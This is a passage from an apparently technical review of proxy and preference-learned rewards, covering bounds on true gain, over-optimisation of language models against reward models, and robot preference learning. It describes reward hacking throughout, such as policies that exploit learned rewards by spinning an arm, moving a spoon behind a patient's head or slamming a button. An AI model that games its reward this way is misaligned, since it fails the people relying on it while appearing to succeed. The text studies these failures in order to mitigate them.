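where $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves the same covariance rule for a language model choosing its next word, with a score from a stronger model in place of the proxy.

The formula explains why training on the shaped reward works in the corridor example, even though that reward had a correlation of −0.85 with the true reward. Both rewards ranked all policies identically. Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$. Because the shift is the same for every action, the covariance is unchanged, and training on the shaped reward still improves the policy.

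A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that improves the policy's behavior in one state can worsen it in another. In general, a small step of ordinary gradient training on the proxy raises the true return if the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the parameters form an angle of less than 90 degrees. Like the covariance, this condition describes only the next small step, and both gradients change as the policy does.

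### How much improvement a correlation can guarantee

A designer would rather know the total effect of training. Laidlaw and colleagues give a lower bound on this effect using the correlation $r$ under the base policy and the new policy's distance from the base policy.

To measure that distance, rescale a policy's visit counts so that they add up to 1. This gives the share of time $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ that the policy spends on each state and action. The *chi-squared divergence* between the new policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\pi_0$ is

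$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right)^2.$$

It is zero if the two policies spend their time alike, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does something that was rare before. Let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the changes in average true and proxy reward from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the rewards under $\pi_0$. The bound is

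$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof is short. Standardise both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call the results $Z$ and $\tilde Z$. Write $\tilde Z=rZ+E$, where $E$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't predict. Under the base policy, $E$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. Averaging over the new policy's behaviour gives

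$$\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}=r\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}_\pi[E].$$

Any proxy gain that doesn't come from true reward must come from the last term. Since $E$ averages zero under the base policy, that term equals

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[E]=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_0}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\pi_0}}-1\right)E\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives the bound.

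In the example with the three behaviours, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.12 at $t=3$, where the actual gain is 0.16. At $t=5$ it guarantees at least 0.08, and the actual gain is 0.09. The bound is highest at about $t=3.6$, slightly after the true return peaks, so a designer who stopped training there would lose almost no true return.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training on the proxy return minus a penalty,

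$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A higher correlation allows a weaker penalty. They estimate the divergence with a second network, which learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. In the four control tasks, the median true returns over five runs were:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
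|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every task. In traffic and glucose control, it also closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it prevented reward hacking but closed only 11% of that gap.

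The penalty has to compare how often the policies visit each state. Training with a penalty that compares only the actions they choose in each state, as is common for language models, did not improve on the base policy in the glucose or pandemic tasks. If a glucose controller gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, its individual actions look similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

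A chi-squared limit also restricts rare actions more tightly than a limit on the more common *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$ over the new policy's behaviour. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, compares the two for an action that the old policy takes with probability $\delta$. The highest probability the new policy can give that action shrinks like $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under a fixed KL limit and like $\sqrt\delta$ under a fixed chi-squared limit. If $\delta$ is one in a million, these are about 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

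*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a simpler but much weaker guarantee that, in a task of $H$ steps, the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus $2H$ times the largest reward error anywhere. In the three-behaviour example, the proxy misjudges slamming by 2, so the guarantee subtracts 4 from a proxy gain of at most 0.82. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound avoids this by weighting each error by how often the base policy encounters it.

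To get that advantage, the designer needs the correlation $r$, which depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true return, which a designer without the true reward couldn't do. The penalty is also a poor fit for learning from scratch. A robot arm that starts with random movements must change almost everything it does to press a button, so a penalty for leaving its old behaviour would mostly stop it from learning. The bound is better suited to a designer who already has a decent policy and wants to improve it without breaking it.

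### When a wrong reward teaches faster

Correcting every error in a proxy can slow learning. Russo shows this for *success conditioning*, which runs the current policy, keeps the successful runs and trains the policy to imitate them. For a single choice, this multiplies the probability of each behaviour by its success rate divided by the average success rate. If a proxy defines success, the gain in the true success rate is the covariance between the true and proxy success rates, divided by the average proxy success rate. The covariance rule therefore holds here for a full step of any size.

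Dividing this gain by the one from the true reward gives Russo's formula,

$$\frac{\text{true gain using the proxy}}{\text{true gain using the true reward}}=\frac{\tilde c}{c}\times\text{correlation},$$

where $\tilde c$ and $c$ are the standard deviations of the success rates divided by their means. A proxy can beat the true reward if it separates good behaviours from bad ones sharply enough to make up for an imperfect correlation.

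Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine are erratic, paying 0.5 on average but usually close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably pays about 0.9. If the chance of success equals the payout, imitating successes raises the reliable machine's share of plays only from 1% to 1.8%. Counting a play as a success only if its payout exceeds a fairly high threshold works much better, because the reliable machine nearly always passes and the others mostly fail. But if the threshold is too high, the reliable machine seldom reaches it while the erratic ones sometimes do, so training favours them and lowers the average payout.

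*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect under the ordinary softmax gradient. It classifies a proxy's errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how they affect the rise in true reward.

The most familiar harmful error gives a bad output the highest proxy reward, so training eventually settles on that output. Errors tend to be benign when an output's proxy reward is below the starting average. Such an output generally loses probability, and how far too low its reward is makes little difference. Losing probability is a problem only if the output is actually the best one. Errors on very unlikely outputs also tend to matter little, because the gradient multiplies each output's influence by its probability.

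However, the theorem behind this last claim applies only when the misjudged outputs start out very unlikely. It bounds how far apart training on the proxy and training on the true reward can drift, and the starting probability it allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose each output has a separate score, the largest error is 2, and the two policies' probabilities must stay within one percentage point of each other. Even for a training time of 1, the misjudged outputs must start with a combined probability below about one in two million. The slamming arm's starting probability of 1% is far above that limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

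Errors in a proxy reward that help training are more surprising. Suppose a model can produce a rare excellent output with reward 1, a common mediocre one with reward 0.8, and many bad ones with reward −1. Under the ordinary gradient, the mediocre output's score rises faster than the excellent one's because the model produces it more often. As the mediocre output becomes more likely, the probability of the excellent one falls. Once the model almost always gives the mediocre answer, its outputs hardly vary in reward, and the gradient nearly vanishes.

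Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long. Let $p_\star$ be the starting probability of the excellent output. Training on the true reward takes time at least of order $p_\star^{-14/13}$ to get close to the best return. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest reward takes time at most of order $p_\star^{-1}$ to get there. The difference between the two times grows without limit as $p_\star$ shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when $p_\star$ is one in a million.

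By the same argument, giving partial credit to a bad output is a second harmful error in a proxy, because training can stall at that output even though the proxy still ranks the best output highest.

Whether a stall is good or bad depends on which behaviour the proxy ranks highest. In the slamming example, the proxy gives pressing a middling reward and slamming, which is rare, the highest. Under the ordinary gradient, the score for pressing at first rises 15 times as fast as the score for slamming. A long stall at pressing would be good here, because it would keep the arm from learning to slam while it lasted.

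Shang and colleagues tested partial credit in training a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow instructions. Each prompt came with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

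Whether training on a proxy raises the true reward depends on more than the starting probabilities. In some cases with one easy and one hard requirement, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed without it. An all-or-nothing reward also gives no signal if the model never meets both requirements. For that situation, Shang and colleagues cite earlier work that began with partial credit and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward.

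The theory covers one prompt and one complete output at a time. It assumes a softmax over scores that are linear in the parameters, and it uses exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. All the large experiments are with language models. A robot task has hundreds of steps, and partial credit can work differently there because resting on the button brings the arm to where it can press. Shang and colleagues find a comparable effect in their own setting when mediocre and excellent outputs share many features. Moving toward one then also raises the score of the other, and if the two are extremely similar, learning may need the credit for the mediocre output. A distance proxy for the button task is probably a case like this, but their theorems don't cover it.

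### Over-optimisation

Researchers call further training on a proxy *over-optimisation* when it lowers the true reward. The standard account is from 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large fixed reward model as a simulated teacher for language models. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against them. As the optimised model moved away from the original, the teacher's reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the two, then fell.

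The pattern also appears in tasks where a program can check the answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a language model wrote several solutions to each school mathematics problem and a reward model picked one. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrates. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar solutions from the reward model's score made accuracy rise steadily instead.

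Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: with $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

Optimizing a policy against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws. A policy that may move only a little (small $K$) can favor better responses only slightly, and a reward model trained on few responses (small $M$) can't identify an exceptional one. Raising $K$ above about $\log M$ lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes with no further gain in true reward, while keeping it well below $\log M$ misses some of the available improvement.

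In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and smaller models learned from the labels. For the smallest model, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence that returns diminish sharply than that $\sqrt{\log M}$ is the exact formula. If gains do follow $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

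The theory treats each response's quality as independent of the others, so the reward model can't use what it learns about one response to score a similar one. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. The law also concerns reward models learned from comparisons. A handwritten proxy has no $M$, and its errors don't shrink until someone corrects it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that limited optimisation can help even with a very poor proxy. They penalise KL divergence from a safe starting distribution, which produces the same exponential weighting as in the three-behaviour example. If the safe policies differ in true reward, some proxy and some amount of optimisation beat the starting point, however little information about the true reward the designer can convey. Under further assumptions,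 a fully capable agent that maximises such a proxy does far worse than the starting point. The result shows that a good stopping point exists for some proxy, but not where a designer should stop with the proxy at hand.

A more accurate reward model doesn't remove the need to stop training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference model on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak rating from that reference model than those trained with judges that answered immediately.

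Training a medium-sized reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer that learned from it reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. A writer that learned from the untrained judge for the same length of time was rated 542. Larger judges generally helped. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of differences between them. The reference model matches readers' votes only 79% of the time on human-written stories, and it may be less reliable on the unusual stories that appear late in training.

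None of these peaks is visible in the proxy return, but people who compare the current policy's behaviour have a better chance of noticing them. Fifty clips of the arm's starting policy have a 60% chance of containing no slam. At the peak of the true return, that chance is about 1%, so people would almost certainly see a slam and could mark it as worse than a press.

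## Why do rewards learned from preferences alone succeed or fail in robotics?

Comparisons can train a robot without any proxy, so a proxy is worth having only if it saves comparisons or prevents failures.

### From PEBBLE to a drone flying loops

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method wasted people's first comparisons on clips of random movement, and it wasted past experience by learning only from fresh experience of the current policy. Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel changed both in PEBBLE (2021), a method that Lee and colleagues later described step by step in their benchmark.

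PEBBLE begins with a phase of exploration before anyone compares anything. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited,

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those on record. An arm trained this way doesn't try to press the button, but it does move widely, so the first clips differ enough for a person to choose between them. The bonus is there to make the clips instructive, and nobody expects it to improve the policy.

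PEBBLE's other change is to recompute the reward of every stored step after each update to the reward model. Without this, the stored rewards would be out of date once new comparisons had changed the model. Recomputing them lets PEBBLE use a learning algorithm that also learns from the movements of earlier policies, which requires no further human effort. PEBBLE is still a common baseline, including in Cao and colleagues' robot experiments.

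A recent success on real hardware comes from Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They taught a 220-gram drone to fly continuous vertical loops from 1,000 comparisons of clips lasting 1.25 seconds. Their method trains five reward models side by side and treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. In place of the Bradley-Terry formula it uses

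$$P(A\succ B)=G\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a clip's average predicted return, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that return, and $G$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If clip A leads by 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.92. With uncertainties of 2, the same lead gives only 0.64. The policy also earns a random bonus, which tends to be larger where the five models disagree, and the model that predicts the newest answers worst restarts from random weights before each round of training.

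Merk and colleagues first used a simulated teacher that applied a handwritten reward for flying loops. A policy trained directly on that reward reached an average score of 432 over three runs (standard deviation 191). Their method reached 382 (81), or 88% of that score, and a standard preference-based method reached 239 (158), or 55%. With deviations this large, three runs are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the effects of the method's separate components are even less certain. Adding the exploration bonus lowered the score from 281 to 154, and restarting the worst model then raised it to 382.

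Next, the person who had written the reward labelled the clips by eye. Training and labelling took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew loops on the real drone without further training, as did the policies trained with the simulated teacher. Merk and colleagues also used the same settings to train a policy to fly a vertical figure-eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

Excluding ties, this person's choices agreed with the handwritten reward on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure is for one person, and the program had picked some of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them. Such pairs are probably close calls, so agreement on random pairs may well be higher. Even so, the 88% score measures how well the method recovers a handwritten reward that only loosely matched its own designer's preferences.

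### Fewer, better questions

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, need only ten comparisons, but their robot starts from demonstrations, not from preferences alone. In one task, a simulated arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Only four of them matter, including the distance to the laptop and how upright the mug is.

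Ten demonstrations give a first estimate of the weights. But a demonstrator focused on avoiding the laptop may neglect the distance to the person, which makes the estimated weight for that distance misleading. Merker and colleagues detect neglected features from their variation in the demonstrations and discard their estimated weights. The program then shows the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Most of these comparisons concern the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

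After five comparisons, the new method scored 13% higher on average than a standard method that kept the misleading estimates. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons. Twelve participants in a user study also taught the robot more successfully with the new method, and telling them which feature to watch helped further. The study gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the detection step. Telling people which feature to watch also has a drawback, because people who look only at the distance to the person don't show how much of that distance they would give up to keep the mug upright. In simulation, the benefit of the instruction sometimes peaked after a few comparisons and then declined.

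Ten preference answers are enough to make good progress on learning eight reward weights, but a neural network that has to find the relevant features itself needs far more. In *PrefPI* (2026), policies that already succeeded about half the time on three manipulation tasks improved when trained on 50 labelled trajectories per round. A method that fitted a reward model to the labels did much worse than two that steered the policy directly toward the preferred trajectories, possibly because 50 labels were too few for an accurate model.

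The robot's own movements can also make comparisons more informative. *UBP2* (2026) plans movements with a learned model of the environment and favours those it is uncertain about. In most tasks, it succeeded earlier than the methods that did not favour uncertain movements.

### Comparisons that miss where the policy goes next

A reward model is reliable only near the behaviour that people have compared, and training a policy on it moves the policy away from that behaviour. Suppose every clip so far shows the robot's hand between 10 and 30 centimetres from the button, and people prefer the closer ones. The network learns that closer is better over that range. Inside 10 centimetres it is extrapolating, so its output might keep rising toward the button or might peak to one side of it. Because the policy moves toward the highest output, it tends to end up where the network overestimates the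 reward.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons are accurate on familiar trajectories but unreliable on new ones that the policy reaches by exploring. Errors close to the current policy do the most harm because they directly mislead its next update. Earlier work mostly tried to save effort by choosing the best pairs from the recordings. But no choice of pairs helps if the recordings lack the behaviour that matters, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw when their tomato-watering policy stayed in one part of its grid.

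Zhu and colleagues therefore send the agent into thinly sampled regions near the current policy. They draw comparisons from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips, so the model learns about the new regions without getting worse on the old ones. On a range of simulated control tasks, their method made better use of both comparisons and experience than existing methods.

### Features that merely accompany success

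A reward model can also fail because it relies on the wrong feature of the clips it has seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave reward models 52,326 comparisons per task and every input on which the true reward depends. The models then predicted new comparisons very well, but the policies trained on them were poor:

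| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the poor policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward, so policy training had optimized that reward as intended. In the reaching task, for example, the poor policy scored 45 and the good one scored 3.

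That poorly performing policy folds the arm and spins it as fast as possible. Arms that moved faster had done slightly better in the training clips, so the network learned a small positive reward for speed. This hardly affected its predictions for ordinary clips. But the learned reward put no limit on this bonus, so at speeds far beyond any in the data, it outweighed everything else.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions (spoon minus mouth) shrank along with the distance between them. The network relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

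Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy, but it didn't help with feeding, where the network had learned to use a relevant input incorrectly. Withholding relevant inputs made policies much worse. When the reward model had no information about the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The policy itself didn't need this information, since one trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

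The reward models were trained on less behaviour than the number of comparisons suggests. Exactly 52,326 pairs can be formed from 324 trajectories, so the comparisons probably came from about 324 trajectories. Tien and colleagues produced all the trajectories in advance by adding random noise to an expert's actions. Comparisons collected during training would probably have exposed the spinning arm.

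### Why high accuracy guarantees so little

The arm that waits, presses or slams the button shows how accurate predictions can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the comparisons come from the arm's starting policy, which waits with probability 0.70, presses with 0.29 and slams with 0.01. A reward model gives waiting and pressing their true rewards, 0 and 0.6, but gives slamming 1 instead of −1. It correctly predicts every comparison between waiting and pressing, which make up 95% of all comparisons between different behaviours. Its average error over the data is 0.02. Yet the best policy under this model always slams, which earns a true return of −1, while always pressing would earn 0.6.

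More generally, let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let

$$\varepsilon=\sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,\big|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big|$$

be the average error of the learned reward $\hat R$. The model misjudges a policy's return by at most the sum of its errors weighted by the visit counts $F^\pi$, so

$$\big|J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_R(\pi)\big|\le\sum_{s,a}F^\pi(s,a)\,\big|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big|\le C_\pi\,\varepsilon,\qquad C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{F^\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}.$$

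The factor $C_\pi$ is large if the policy often does something that is rare in the data. Now let $\pi^\star$ be the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the learned reward. The learned return of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as that of $\pi^\star$, so its regret is at most the sum of the two misjudgements:

$$J_R(\pi^\star)-J_R(\hat\pi)\le\big(C_{\pi^\star}+C_{\hat\pi}\big)\,\varepsilon.$$

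If the data contain every action in every state, a small enough error therefore guarantees low regret. The rarer the rarest behaviour is, the smaller the error must be. In the example, slamming can overtake pressing only if the average error is at least 0.016. If only one clip in a million showed a slam, an average error of 0.0000016 would be enough for slamming to overtake pressing. So however small the error is, there are data for which a model with that error leads to high regret. If a behaviour is missing from the data, the factor is infinite and a bound of this kind guarantees nothing, as *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out for its own version.

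The two factors also show that the learned reward has to be accurate both on the behaviour one hopes to match and on the behaviour that training produces. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds the same for language models. A test set drawn from old clips does not measure accuracy on either kind of behaviour.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four actions in which the best policy under the fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short on average, however many comparisons are used. A *pessimistic* policy, which maximises a cautious lower estimate of the reward, has a shortfall that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains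 that maximising the estimates directly requires good data on every option, since a bad option with few samples can look best by luck. With pessimism, good data is needed only on the option the policy is meant to match.

Pessimism is hard to apply to neural networks because it needs a reliable measure of uncertainty. Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for leaving the training data, and the results got even worse. They suggest that the policy could also exploit the network that estimated the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also relies on a trained network and worked much better, but it kept the policy close to one that already behaved acceptably.

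Merk and colleagues instead gave their drone a bonus for uncertainty. This makes sense while people are still comparing clips, because an overrated manoeuvre soon appears in a clip and loses a comparison, but nothing corrects the error after the comparisons stop.

### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

A policy trained alongside a reward model can succeed even when the final learned reward is poor. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* shows this by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from random weights.

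In one experiment with 2,000 comparisons, McKinney, Duan and colleagues trained a policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how much this original policy trained between rounds, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. More training made the original policy run better but caused new policies trained on the finished reward to run worse.

The likely reason is that a well-practised policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons rarely show the stages between stumbling and running, and a new policy begins by stumbling. The original policy avoided this problem because it learned its first steps from an earlier version of the reward model, when clumsy clips were still common. The experiment left out PEBBLE's exploration phase, which might have supplied some of the missing clips.

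The same thing happened in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy seldom went outside, so the data included little about the outer room, and a single network sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many did worse, with true returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Each network gives accidental high rewards in different places, so averaging reduces them. In a smaller grid, extra practice did no comparable harm.

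This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, for instance with a different robot or a better learning algorithm. A designer who needs only the trained policy can discard the reward after training.

### A wrong model of how people judge clips

Even with perfect coverage, the reward will be wrong if the program misreads people's answers. The standard assumption is that people compare the summed rewards of the two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how well the robot acted, given where it started. They apply regret to a clip. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discount, a clip's regret is

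$$V^\star(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^\star(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^\star(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip the robot takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. A Bradley-Terry model based on regret predicts that 98% of people would choose the first, which seems much closer to what people would do.

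Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid-world driving task. The regret model predicted these comparisons better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. The regret model's main drawbacks are that the program has to estimate $V^\star$ again whenever the reward changes, and that people have to recognise good decisions, which is harder outside their expertise.

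Summed reward also has a theoretical weakness. Rewards of −1 per step and +1 per step predict the same answers for any two clips of equal length, as long as neither clip reaches the goal. But the first makes the robot hurry to the goal, while the second makes it stay away forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward, while comparisons based on summed reward can fail to in several situations, including tasks of variable length.

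*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then learns how much each action loses compared with the best one. Without a discount, this is the true reward shaped with $V^\star$ as the potential, so it ranks all policies correctly. The wrong assumption would therefore do no harm if the program learned this reward exactly, but that requires unlimited data and a network that makes no errors.

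When actions have deterministic outcomes, experimenters can reduce the mismatch by choosing clips that start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because regret and summed reward then give the same prediction. Experimenters can also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people followed a chosen model closely after being trained in it. When people had to apply their training to a new task, however, adherence to one of the models disappeared, perhaps because the exercise was tiring. Rewording the question was much easier but had a clear effect only in some cases.

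People can also reveal their judgement by interrupting a robot to correct it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people. One version of the method assumes that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse up to the interruption, and another that it first looked better and then worse. Each turns a single interruption into many comparisons between earlier and later moments. These comparisons worked well for predicting interruptions, but comparing the corrected movement with the planned one was better for inferring the person's goal.

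### What a starting proxy could ease

A learned reward is itself a proxy for the true reward, so, as with any proxy, a small step of training on it helps only while the two covary under the current policy. A designer who starts with a proxy and then collects comparisons is using one imperfect reward to help build another, and whether that helps depends on the kind of failure.

A good proxy could help most with poor coverage. Merk and colleagues' drone often got no further than half a flip without a shaping reward, and a proxy that rewards speed around the circle would probably have taken it further. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers theoretical support. It draws its comparisons from near-optimal runs in a learned model of the environment, which removes the coverage factor for the reward from its regret bound. A proxy that leads the policy close to the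 best behaviour would have a similar effect, at least on $C_{\pi^\star}$. It would help less with $C_{\hat\pi}$, which depends on how the policy changes in later training, so people still have to compare new behaviour as it appears.

A proxy could also prevent some reliance on the wrong features. In the feeding task, a designer could write the distance between spoon and mouth into the proxy, and that distance would increase again if the spoon moved behind the patient's head. Where the proxy already predicts people's answers, the loss is small, so the correction term is less likely to learn a feature that merely accompanies success. But it could still learn a small bonus for speed from the answers the proxy doesn't predict, and the arm could still spin. If neither the proxy nor the network has any information about the food, the robot will keep spilling it.

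A proxy could help or hurt the training of a second policy. It still rewards a clumsy new policy for getting closer to the goal, even where the correction term has no data. But a good proxy also makes the original policy competent sooner, which leaves fewer clips of clumsy behavior to compare, and the HalfCheetah rewards failed when such clips were scarce. Retraining policies on corrected proxies would show which effect is larger.

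If people judge clips by regret and the program assumes they judge by summed reward, the program will misread their answers even with a proxy reward, because the proxy doesn't change how people judge. For example, people who prefer a clip of the robot's hand approaching a button to one of it idling nearby will seem to contradict a proxy based on distance to the button. The designer can avoid much of this conflict by adding a shaping term that rewards progress toward the button.

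## How can preferences correct a proxy, and how well does this work on robots?

Cao and colleagues correct a proxy with a *residual reward model*, which leaves the proxy unchanged and learns only a correction to add to it. The method clearly outperformed learning from preferences alone on simulated robot arms, though the proxies in these tests were closely related to the true rewards.

### A fixed proxy and a learned correction

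The policy trains on the reward

$$\hat R(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)+g\big(s,a,\tilde R(s,a)\big),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $g$ is the correction term, a neural network. Only the network changes during training. It receives the proxy's value along with the state and action. This adds no information if the network already has the full state, but it spares the network from working out a distance from 39 raw numbers. In a version that learns from camera images it does add information, because the proxy uses the robot's own measurement of where its hand is.

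Suppose a person compares two 50-step clips from the button task, where the proxy is the negative distance between hand and button. In the first, the hand rests exactly on the button, for a proxy return of 0. In the second, it holds the button down from 0.02 to one side, for a proxy return of −1. The person prefers the second clip, but the proxy alone gives that answer a probability of only 0.27. If the correction adds 0.1 at every step where the button is down, the second clip's return rises to 4 and the probability to 0.98. The network doesn't have to learn from comparisons that the hand should approach the button, because the proxy already rewards that.

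Cao and colleagues justify the sum with Bayes' rule. Suppose that, before any comparisons, the true reward for each state and action follows a normal distribution centred on the proxy's value, with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable reward, given the comparisons, is then the one that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde R+g)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{s,a}g(s,a)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. The first term fits people's answers and the second pulls the correction toward zero. A designer who trusts the proxy would choose a small $\sigma^2$, which makes the pull stronger.

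To see the two terms compete, let the correction be a single number $b$, a bonus for any clip that contains a press, and let $\sigma^2=1$. One answer in favour of the press gives $b=0.60$, which raises the predicted probability of that answer from 0.27 to 0.40. Ten such answers give $b=2.24$ and a probability of 0.78. A few answers therefore move the reward only slightly away from the proxy, while many can overrule it. (The derivation in the 2025 version of the paper averages the loss over the comparisons without shrinking the penalty to match, so ten answers would still give 0.60.)

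The experiments replace the penalty with a tanh function at the end of the network, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. This limits the correction but doesn't favour small corrections over large ones within the limit, so the method only loosely resembles the estimate that motivates it.

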